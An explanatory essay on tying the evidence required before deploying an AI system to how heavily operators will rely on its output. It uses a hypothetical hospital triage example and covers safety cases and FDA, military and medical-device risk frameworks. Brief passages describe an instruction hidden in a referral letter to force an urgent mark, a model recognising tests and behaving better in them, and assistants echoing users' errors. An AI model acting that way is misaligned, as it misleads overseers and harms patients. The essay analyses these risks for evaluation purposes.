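# Matching the evidence required of an AI system to how heavily people will rely on it

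## What it means to rely on an AI system, and what counts as evidence

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort cases, flag risks and recommend what to do next. Before such a system goes into use, the developer, the organisation deploying it or a regulator has to decide how much testing is enough. The evidence bar is the amount and kind of evidence they require before they allow a given use. They can set it by looking only at the system's accuracy and its behaviour under attack, or they can also consider how heavily people will depend on its output.

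Suppose two organisations deploy the same model. In the first, a trained employee reaches a view on each case and then consults the model as a second opinion. In the second, the model's output is the decision and nobody reviews the case. The model makes the same mistakes in both, but in the first the employee has a chance to catch them before they harm anyone. One could argue that both organisations should have to produce the same evidence before they start, since the model is the same and a second opinion can become the only opinion without anyone announcing it. One could also argue that the first should need less evidence, since testing takes time and money and less depends on each output when a competent person checks it.

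### A hospital that sorts referral letters

A hypothetical hospital receives 100,000 referral letters a year, each from a family doctor asking for a patient to see a specialist. Someone at the hospital must judge how soon each patient should be seen. In many health systems, clinicians or experienced nurses do this by hand, according to *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* (Foley, Hession and colleagues, 2026). The letters vary in quality, and staff sometimes rank a patient's urgency too low or too high. At the hypothetical hospital, an AI system marks each letter urgent or not urgent, then passes it to a clerk, who stands in for the nurse to keep the case simple. The clerk may read every letter, skim them, or never open them.

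Some invented figures show how much depends on the clerk. Say that 10,000 of the letters describe urgent problems and that the system marks 200 of those as not urgent. A clerk who reads everything and catches nine in ten of these mistakes lets 20 urgent patients slip into the slow queue each year. A clerk who skims and catches half lets through 100. If the clerk never opens a letter, all 200 go through. The share of wrong outputs that the operator acts on, the error acceptance rate, has risen from 10% to 100% while the system's accuracy has stayed where it was. (The system also errs the other way, and routine letters marked urgent take early appointments from people who need them.)

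*Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies of programs that triage outpatient referrals and classed eight of them as prototypes. Only one program, at a hospital in Chile, was in daily use, and staff there used it voluntarily to correct their own misclassifications. The review's search ended in February 2024, so the accuracy figures in these studies are no guide to how accurate current language models are.

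### Trust and reliance

The operator is the person or organisation that uses an AI system's output to decide or act, here the clerk and, ultimately, the hospital. Reliance is the observable behaviour of acting on that output. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, distinguishes reliance from trust, though everyday speech treats them as the same thing.

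Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is roughly the expectation that a machine or a person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. In their model, which draws on social psychology, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

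People can also rely on a system without trusting it, and this case matters more for deciding how much evidence to require. A load of 100,000 letters over 250 working days is 400 a day, which gives a single clerk working eight hours without a break 72 seconds for each. Even a clerk with a low opinion of the system will accept most of its marks, because there is no time to check them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes the same possibility in general terms, and adds that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. The hospital would therefore learn little about what happens to the letters from a survey in which the clerks report healthy scepticism.

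People can rely on a system too much or too little. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, as when the clerk sends an urgent letter to the slow queue because the system marked it for that queue. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output, as when the clerk overrules an urgent mark that was right and the patient waits. Lee and See, who use the older terms misuse and disuse, give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so reduced the benefit of having them.

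Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. If the system marks 99 letters in 100 correctly, a clerk who accepts every mark will be right just as often. Raees and Papangelis would not count this as appropriate reliance, because the clerk is merely complying. The clerk does nothing to protect the patient whose letter the system gets wrong.

### How a person can decide and still depend on the system

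An organisation can automate some parts of a decision and leave others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. At the hospital, acquiring information means getting the text out of a scanned letter. Analysis means picking out symptoms and history and estimating the risk. The decision is whether to mark the case as urgent, and the action is making the booking.

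Reliance can therefore be high even when a person formally decides. For example, the hospital could leave the marking to the clerk but, to save time, have the system show a two-line summary instead of the letter. The clerk would make every decision, but if the summary left out that the patient had lost ten kilos since the spring, the clerk could not discover this by reading the summary more carefully.

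Something similar happened aboard the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, in one of the accidents that Lee and See cite. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew, who had full authority to check it, did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent case, in which lawyers who also had full authority to check submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all produced by a language model.

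Any deployment therefore needs two descriptions. Declared reliance is the role that a developer or deployer says the system will have in a decision. Actual reliance is the role it has in practice, which one learns by observing what operators do. The hospital may state in its approval file that a clerk reviews every mark, while its computer logs show the clerk opening one letter in twelve. This gap can arise without anyone lying. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintentional, and psychologists have long studied one cause of it, automation complacency, in which people check a system less because it has usually been right.

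Reports of harm give some idea of how persistent overreliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of incidents over the past decade. The database contains only reported failures, so it misses overreliance that nobody notices.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

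Evidence for a deployment decision is stronger the more closely the test resembles the use. From weakest to strongest, the kinds of evidence are benchmark scores, adversarial testing, tests on realistic inputs, trials with operators, and field monitoring. This ranking is rough, since a test on 10,000 real letters can be more informative than a trial with six clerks on a quiet afternoon.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. It costs little to run and is repeatable, but it doesn't test the system on the hospital's own letters or with its clerk. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people try to make the system fail. A tester at the hospital might misspell drug names or bury one alarming symptom in a page of old history. This finds failures that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but it doesn't show how often they will occur, because testers deliberately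 choose difficult inputs.

Tests on realistic inputs supply that estimate. The hospital runs the system on letters it has already received and compares the marks with specialists' judgements. All ten studies that Lim Fung and colleagues reviewed used past records this way, and they show the method's weaknesses. One study, on eye referrals, kept back only 52 letters for its final test. Another team changed up to 10% of its labels while cleaning the data, so the human answers used for comparison contained errors too. Two teams also tested their systems on new referrals. In one of these pilots, on 88 patients with possible inflammatory arthritis, the model scored 0.81 and the clinicians 0.79 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but the margins of error were four times as large as the difference.

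None of these tests has to involve the clerk, but a trial with operators does, and its results can be very different. In a randomised study of 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios using either a language model or a source of their own choosing. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Neither standard benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted this drop.

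The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are far behind current ones, and members of the public are not hospital staff, so the study doesn't show how large the gap would be for the clerk. Such trials are still needed, because a model's performance alone can differ from a person's performance with it, and one has to measure both. The effect of giving people a model also varies by task. In trials with physicians discussed in the 2026 review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to diagnosis (median scores of 76% with it and 74% without). On questions of how to manage a patient, it raised scores by 6.5 percentage points, though physicians took about two minutes longer per case.

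Different tests of the same product can also give conflicting results. In a pilot, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested applications with scripted prompts, red teaming, and sessions in which testers used them for everyday tasks (NIST, 2025). On a risk scale that runs up to 10, a travel planner scored 0.72 with scripted prompts and 2.36 in everyday use, while a meal planner scored 6.30 with scripted prompts and 2.80 in everyday use. The scripts contained only five and eight prompts, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but a scripted test can evidently understate or overstate the risk found in everyday use.

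Field monitoring follows the system after launch, on live cases and with its real operators. At the Chilean hospital, the tool flagged 87 of 4,472 referrals as mislabelled over seven months. This kind of evidence ranks highest because nothing in it is simulated, but it arrives too late to support the first decision to deploy. It also depends on somebody noticing the errors. When a clerk reads every letter, the clerk's disagreements with the system are logged and can be counted. But if nobody reads the letters, the hospital discovers an urgent patient marked as routine only when the patient reaches the front of the slow queue or falls seriously ill before then. Heavier reliance therefore makes monitoring harder, unless the hospital pays someone to read a sample of letters independently.

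### The safety case

No single test settles whether to deploy a system, so engineers in hazardous industries assemble their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to other fields, including healthcare and high-rise building safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common format with three parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them.

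The hospital might claim that, with a clerk reading every letter, the system will delay no more than 20 urgent patients a year. Its evidence might be a test on past letters, which puts the system's misses at 200 a year, and a trial in which clerks failed to catch one miss in ten. The hospital would multiply the two to get 20, and defend the assumption that clerks will behave in routine work as they did in the trial. Because the claim includes the clerk's reading, the case no longer covers the hospital's practice once the clerk starts to skim, even if the software is unchanged.

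Feakins and colleagues hold that a safety case should accompany a system from early development until retirement, and they criticize much recent work on advanced AI for concentrating on release. They note that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash would not be enough. They also warn against "paper safety", in which the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose objection they discuss, thinks safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He is partly right, because people who write a document to reach a given conclusion have little incentive to look for facts against it. But without an argument, readers cannot tell which use the test results support.

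A hospital that rents its model faces a further difficulty. Lee and colleagues observe that AI applications often depend on language models that another company maintains and may update without notice. After an update, the hospital is using a model that it hasn't tested on past letters. The clerk, who learned which marks to doubt by working with the old model, may have no sign that the model has changed.

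## Deciding whether reliance should set the evidence bar

An AI system's mistake harms a patient only if the system makes it, an operator acts on it, and the action turns out badly. Multiplying these chances by the number of outputs gives the harm to expect in a year:

Expected harm per year = number of outputs × error rate × error acceptance rate × chance that an accepted error does harm

The hypothetical hospital's system marks 100,000 letters a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Those 1,000 mistakes are the 200 urgent letters it marks as routine and 800 routine letters it marks as urgent. Suppose one in ten accepted mistakes harms a patient. Then 10 patients are harmed each year if a clerk reads every letter and accepts 10% of the mistakes, 50 if the clerk skims and accepts 50%, and 100 if nobody opens the letters.

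The hospital can also start from the number of harmed patients it will tolerate and work out the error rate it can allow. If it will tolerate 10 a year, the system may get 1% of letters wrong when the clerk reads everything, 0.2% when the clerk skims, and 0.1% when nobody reads. Showing that a system errs once in a thousand letters takes a larger test than showing that it errs once in a hundred, so the hospital needs more evidence as reliance grows. The hospital can't judge the system by its error rate alone, because the harm also depends on how much the clerk checks. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, make the same complaint about published "hallucination" rates, which do not show whether users correct the errors or copy them into other documents.

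### What the formula leaves out

The formula multiplies averages, so it underestimates harm when the mistakes that slip past the clerk are more harmful than the others. Suppose the clerk saves time by reading only the 10,600 letters marked urgent, correcting all 800 wrong marks among them but never seeing the 200 urgent letters in the slow queue. The error acceptance rate is 20%, so the formula predicts 20 harmed patients. But overlooking an urgent case is usually worse than booking a routine one too early. If 40% of the overlooked cases lead to harm, and only 2.5% of the needless urgent bookings would have, the average over all 1,000 mistakes is still 10%, but 80 patients come to harm.

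A more serious assumption is that all mistakes are equally easy to spot. A clerk will notice if a letter that mentions a suspected tumour in its first line is marked routine, but may well accept the same mark on a letter that mentions weight loss once, in a paragraph about knee pain. Say the clerk accepts 5% of glaring mistakes and 60% of plausible ones. An older system makes 800 glaring and 200 plausible mistakes a year, of which the clerk accepts 160 and 16 harm a patient. A newer system makes half as many mistakes, but 400 of its 500 are plausible, so the clerk accepts 245 and about 25 patients are harmed, roughly 50% more than before.

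Language models tend to make plausible mistakes because they learn to produce text that fits its context. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of a clinical summary that turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy". A doctor who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt the allergy. They also cite an evaluation of summaries that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote for 100 emergency visits. Of these summaries, 42% contained invented content and 47% had clinically relevant omissions, though reviewers rated the average potential harm as low.

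Forming a view first doesn't necessarily protect the operator. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, a 2026 study, people ranked items in a survival exercise and then took advice from an AI assistant. The more wrong items a person's first ranking contained, the more wrong items the assistant recommended, and people whose own mistakes were repeated in the advice did worse in the end. An employee who wants a second opinion from a model would be wise to leave their own opinion out of the prompt.

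Acceptance of errors also varies with the task. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compared people's accuracy with and without misleading advice. The advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts on an art task, and from 51% to 44% among participants in a professional dermatology task. Both the tasks and the participants differed, so we can't attribute the smaller drop to expertise alone. Still, the hospital would be unwise to assume that its own staff will accept errors at the rate found in another study.

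The formula also ignores underreliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a fuller equation for the accuracy of a person who takes advice from an AI system. The person ends up right if both were right, if the person was right and rejects wrong advice, or if the person was wrong and takes right advice. Suppose the clerk alone would sort 90% of letters correctly, the system sorts 99% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A sceptical clerk gives up a correct view for wrong advice 10% of the time, and a wrong view for correct advice only 20% of the time. About 8,100 letters a year then end up in the wrong queue, compared with 1,000 if the clerk accepts every mark.

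The expected-harm formula would give 19 harmed patients for the sceptical clerk and 100 for the compliant one. But if every wrongly sorted letter carries the same 10% chance of harm, the true figures are about 810 and 100. People who resist bad advice may also resist good advice. In the art task, participants who did better under misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

Heavy reliance is therefore not a fault in itself, because relying on a system that is more accurate than the person prevents harm. But the hospital has to know that the system is more accurate, and heavy reliance also makes monitoring harder. The case for the rule depends less on the arithmetic than on the fact that heavy reliance can be the right policy but is also the one under which a mistaken belief about the system does the most harm.

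### Other ways to set the bar

Developers of the most advanced models usually set the bar by capability. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards or evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that using these thresholds as a proxy for risk is still the most common way such developers decide what risk is acceptable.

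In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) prefer risk thresholds in principle but defend capability thresholds as the best available option for now. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. US aviation, for example, allows a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Advanced AI has had too few incidents to support such estimates, but developers can test what a model can do. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by capability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) is more optimistic about quantifying risk, but adds that a threshold is only meaningful if it is tied to an actual decision.

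Others start from how bad the outcome could be. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says evaluations in high-stakes settings are likely to require more confidence than elsewhere, and lists determining how much rigour a given use requires as an unsolved problem. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind wanted evaluators to prioritise risks with a large potential impact on vulnerable people or large groups, even when these are hard to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research described what amounts to a risk rule, which ranks risks by how undesirable an event is multiplied by how probable it is.

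A single standard for every use has fewer defenders. The European Union's AI Act has something like it, with added duties for every general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever people do with it. A single standard is attractive because nobody can escape a test by understating how a system will be used. Koessler and colleagues accept training thresholds like this one only as a first filter, because the amount of computation is a poor indicator of risk. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold.

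Suppose two hospitals use the same model, but only one has a clerk who reads every letter. A standard based on the model's capabilities or on the severity of an overlooked tumour would require the same evidence from both hospitals, as would a single standard for all systems. A standard based on estimated risk would treat them differently, because the clerk's checking affects the risk. Setting the bar by reliance is therefore a rough way of setting it by risk. It also has the practical advantage that Koessler and colleagues see in capability thresholds, since a hospital can find out how many planted mistakes a clerk catches long before it can find out how many patients come to harm. The bar must still depend on severity, as it does in official tables that combine a model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision, because low-stakes advice such as restaurant recommendations doesn't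 need a clinical trial even if people follow it without question.

Mukundan and colleagues come closest to defending the reliance rule itself. They want institutions to meet an explicit burden of evidence before anyone relies on an AI output in a way that affects a person's rights or prospects. In their view, evidence that a system drafts good messages for a clinician to review does not show that it can safely advise patients alone. Likewise, a trial finding that patients do better when doctors use an AI system supports only the combination of model, doctors and workflow, since the doctors may have obtained missing information or corrected bad recommendations.

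In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more general argument for looking at use. They hold that asking whether a model is safe is meaningful only once a context is specified. The essay supports the reliance rule less than its title suggests, because it is mainly about misuse. It leaves overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside its scope and says that studying models makes sense for those harms. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. The reliance rule is compatible with this more modest position, because the hospital learns the error rate by testing the model and the error acceptance rate by watching its clerks.

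### Misuse

Some of the gravest harms people fear from AI do not involve anyone relying on a wrong output. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who has a model write phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious page. The victim may not know AI played any part, and the criminal is content with the result. Under the expected-harm formula, a model with fewer errors does less harm, but here the damage comes from outputs that work, so a more competent model does more harm.

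Defenders of matching evidence to reliance should concede that the rule covers only harm from mistakes that operators act on, and that misuse needs a separate bar. The model's capability is a better starting point for that bar, although Koessler and colleagues point out that the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, for instance in email scanners, and use red teaming as an early warning of what attackers can do. Either way, a hospital clerk's care is no reason to lower the bar for misuse, because it does nothing to stop a stranger from misusing the same model if it is open to the public.

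Attacks on the hospital itself are a mixed case. Someone could hide an instruction in a referral letter that makes the system mark it urgent. The clerk can catch or accept the false urgent mark, so reliance matters. But the attacker chooses how often this happens, so an error rate measured on last year's letters, which had no hidden instructions, doesn't predict it.

### Good test results can raise reliance

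The rule also seems circular. The hospital tests a system thoroughly because people will rely on it, people rely on it more because of the good results, and the evidence is again too weak for the use. Suppose the hospital buys a model that makes half as many mistakes as the old one and tells its staff so. The clerk used to accept 10% of the mistakes but, reassured, now accepts 40%. Harm from accepted mistakes doubles, from 10 patients a year to 20. It would have fallen only if the clerk's acceptance rate had stayed below 20%.

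There is some evidence that people who rely more on an AI system check it less. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The second correlation is weak, with reported reliance accounting for about 8% of the variation in the use of evidence. The analysis also tested only whether relying and checking go together, not whether good results make people check less.

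The circle ends because people can accept at most all of a system's mistakes. At an error rate of 0.5%, the hospital can expect at most 50 harmed patients a year from accepted mistakes, even if no clerk checks the output. If it can tolerate 50, the clerk's growing confidence cannot push it over the limit. If it can tolerate only 10, it has to set the evidence bar for the acceptance rate it expects some months after launch, or find a way to keep the clerk checking.

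It can also change what it tells the clerk. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a system can meet performance criteria even if no one has shown that its users can identify its limits. A clerk who is told that the system is right 99% of the time has a reason to stop reading the letters, whereas a clerk who is warned that it often misses weight loss in long letters knows which ones to read.

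### Models with no single use

A hospital can describe what it will do with a triage system, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't describe every use, since its customers will use it to sort letters, draft contracts and plan holidays. Koessler and colleagues discuss a version of this objection to risk thresholds, which compares general-purpose models to electricity and holds that nobody can foresee all the consequences and that preventing them all is not the developer's job. They call the concern valid but think it can be managed, as it is in tort and criminal law, where helping to cause a harm isn't enough to make someone liable. Regulators can specify which effects count. They suggest that the case for holding developers responsible is strongest where a single event could do large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held accountable for it.

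The natural way to handle reliance is to divide the work. Mukundan and colleagues would have the provider supply evidence of a model's capabilities and known limitations, and the deployer justify its use in the local setting. The developer doesn't know whether the hospital's clerk reads the letters, but the hospital does or can find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also looks somewhat beyond the model itself. It includes whole systems among the things to audit and lists deployment context as a factor that may matter in choosing which ones.

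This division fails when there is no deployer. Someone who asks a public chatbot about chest pain is the operator, and no organisation has approved that use or trained that person. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which physicians assessed 888 chatbot answers to 222 patients' questions. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13% of the answers could have harmed someone who acted on them. Only the developer can produce the evidence in such cases. It can't classify every use before release, but it can learn from its records that a great many people ask medical questions. It can then treat that as a usage threshold, a level or kind of use that triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards or evidence.

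### What too high a bar costs

While the hospital tests the system, it keeps sorting letters by the old method. If that method is worse, the delay harms patients. Cost is also a problem. At the National Academies workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called it a significant barrier to evaluation and said that more insight generally requires more investment. If only rich hospitals can afford the required tests, the others may end up with something worse, such as staff pasting letters into a public chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose.

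*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) weighs the two kinds of mistake by dividing the harm of deploying an unsafe system by the harm of a needless delay. If this ratio is 100, one should deploy only when the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the system is safe. The evidence needed depends on the odds before testing. If those odds are even, the test results must raise them a hundredfold.

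Suppose the hospital's manual sorting gets 3% of letters wrong and so harms 300 patients a year. The new system, used without a clerk, will harm 100 a year if it is as good as the vendor claims (1% wrong) and 500 if it is bad (5% wrong). Delaying the switch for six months of testing would harm 100 more patients than switching now if the system is good. If it is bad and nobody notices for two years, switching without tests would harm 400 more than manual sorting. That is four times as many, so the hospital should go ahead once the system is four times as likely to be good as bad, or 80% likely to be good. Demanding 99% would be a mistake if the extra certainty took many more months.

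If a clerk checked the system's marks, caught nine mistakes in ten and never overruled a correct mark, even the bad system would harm only 50 patients a year, far fewer than manual sorting, and the hospital could start at once. The bad system would do more harm than manual sorting only if the clerk accepted more than 60% of its mistakes. The harm from delay therefore counts against setting a high bar for every use, but not against the reliance rule, since light reliance makes an early start safe.

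Some costs are hard to treat this way. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit justifies a given risk of death, using aviation industry revenue to measure benefit. They doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to understate risk. A reliance rule creates the same temptation, because a hospital that wants approval with less evidence can promise that a clerk will read every letter. Two of their remedies, outside assessors and checks by the regulator, would also apply here.

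### Which harms the rule fits

Matching evidence to reliance fits best where mistakes are frequent enough to count and an identifiable operator acts on the system's output in an established routine, such as sorting referrals or summarising medical records. The deployer can then estimate how often the system errs and how often staff accept the errors, and can reduce either one.

The formula fits less well when the output is correct but people read too much into it. Mukundan and colleagues imagine an employer whose system accurately predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. Managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. Because no outputs are wrong, the formula gives an expected harm of zero, even though the employer has rejected people for a fault that nobody measured. Heavier reliance on the score makes this worse, so the employer should still have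 to provide more evidence as reliance grows. That evidence needs to address what the score means, which a larger accuracy test would not show.

Raising the evidence bar in proportion to reliance also makes little sense for very rare and very serious harms, because no affordable benchmark could provide the evidence required. Kaur calculates that if a model produced a harmful output once in 10,000 prompts, a benchmark of 520 prompts would find no harmful outputs about 95% of the time. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result is weak evidence about harms rarer than roughly one in 70,000. Kaur concludes that these harms call for other kinds of evidence, which could include skilled red teaming that reliably tells safe models from unsafe ones.

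More testing of the same kind also helps little if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, a possibility that Kaur takes seriously. The hospital's estimates of the error rate and the clerk's acceptance rate would then both come from tests in which the model behaved better than it does in ordinary use, and a test ten times as large would make the hospital more confident in the same misleading result.

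## Classifying the planned reliance before deployment

Before launch, a hospital has no record of how its clerks use an AI system's marks, so someone must work out which tests are needed from the plan alone. Drug regulators and the US military already have procedures for this, though they wrote most of them for software simpler than a language model. The applicant describes the software's job, then rates how much the decision will depend on the software and how bad a wrong decision would be. The two ratings determine how much evidence the applicant must produce.

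### The FDA's draft for drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug, and some of the data it receives now come from AI models. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance that sets out seven steps for showing that such a model is credible. A company first defines the question of interest, which is the decision it wants the model to help with. It then defines the context of use, meaning the model's role and whether other evidence will also inform the decision. Next, it rates the model risk. Finally, it plans the tests, runs them, documents the results and judges whether the model is adequate for that use.

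Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the AI output contributes to the decision relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad the outcome is if the decision is wrong. The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model. Having a doctor review the output may therefore lower the influence rating, but it doesn't change the consequence rating.

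The FDA works through two invented examples. In the first, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The data showed that some participants were at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send those at low risk home. The question of interest is which participants do not need inpatient monitoring. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. The model alone determines who goes home, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

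Drug B is an injectable in multidose vials, and its manufacturer wants an AI model to check the fill level of every vial from camera images. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before releasing the batch. Because of this second source of evidence, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

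The low rating is open to question because the sample catches some of the model's failures much better than others. The FDA gives no figures, but suppose 50 vials are sampled from a batch of 10,000. If the camera slips out of alignment and the model passes a batch in which a tenth of the vials are underfilled, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If the model misses only ten underfilled vials in the whole batch, the sample has about a 5% chance of including one, so the model is almost the only check on scattered mistakes like these.

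Once the company has a risk rating, it writes a credibility plan suited to that rating. The plan describes the model, the data and training behind it, and a test on data that the developers kept separate. For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for only minimal information. For high-risk models, it may ask for all of these details and more, and it expects stricter performance criteria. If a person will work with the model, the company should evaluate the two together.

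The FDA doesn't convert any rating into an error rate or a number of test cases. Both examples stop at the third step, because the right tests depend on the details of each drug programme. A company can work out that Drug A needs more evidence than Drug B, but not how much more.

The guidance is not yet final. The FDA lists it as a draft not for implementation, Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* describes it as pending, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide updated in October 2026, also calls it a draft. Even a final version would only be a recommendation.

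It is hard to predict when a final version will appear. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer have left the agency. The acting commissioner calls AI a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA named as a contact for the draft, said it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the drug centre does plan new guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

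The principle behind the draft looks more secure than the draft itself. In January the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency released ten joint principles for AI in drug development. The second is that validation and oversight should be proportionate to the context of use and the model risk.

### Levels of rigor in military software

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), ties the required work to the rating more explicitly. Under the standard, engineers normally rate a hazard by how severe and how probable an accident would be. The department considers this unworkable for software, because a program written for one application has no failure history from which to estimate a probability. Engineers therefore combine severity with a rating of how much control the software has.

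Severity has four grades. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least a day of work, and negligible if it would do less harm than that. The table gives the level of rigor for each combination of control and severity, with 1 as the strictest.

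| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls equipment, with no chance for anyone to detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
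| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards in place | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing relevant to safety and provides no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

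At level 5, developers have no safety work to do once safety engineers have agreed that the software does not affect safety. At level 4, they run safety tests. At level 3, they run in-depth safety tests and analyze the software's requirements and architecture. Level 2 adds an analysis of the design, and level 1 adds an analysis of the code.

Code analysis makes sense for a missile controller, because an engineer can trace which line of the program opens which valve. It reveals much less about a language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers that no one can read like a program. A hospital that rents its model may not be able to see either the code or the numbers. Under the military rules, a programme that leaves out level 1 work must record the gap as a high risk, and its manager must then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A hospital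 could do the same, so that someone with authority has to accept the risk of anything left unchecked.

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide to applying the standard, has analysts rate each software function separately. They ask what would happen if the function did not run, gave a wrong result, or ran out of order or at the wrong time. At the hospital, these questions would bring up the case of a letter that gets no mark and so enters neither queue. Analysts also list what the system could do beyond what its documents describe. This is sensible for a general-purpose language model, since a busy clerk might start asking it to draft replies to family doctors as well.

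The standard may change. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version as current. According to DeLuca and Vega's slides, *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), the amendment supported a plan for reducing civilian harm, and a technical group has since found 62 gaps in the standard. The officials in charge were still considering whether to revise it or adopt a civilian standard.

NASA sorts its software into classes partly by the "extent to which humans depend upon the system", and applies fewer and less rigorous requirements to the lower classes.

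### Medical software and the EU AI Act

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework in 2014 for software that is itself a medical device. Manufacturers state whether the software's output will inform a patient's care, drive it, or be used to treat or diagnose. They combine this with the seriousness of the patient's condition (non-serious, serious or critical) to get a category from I to IV. For a critical condition, software that informs care is in category II, software that drives it is in III, and software that treats or diagnoses is in IV.

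These labels describe what the information is for, with little indication of whether anyone checks it. The IMDRF counts triage as driving care, so the hospital's system would probably fall in the same category whether the clerk read every letter or none.

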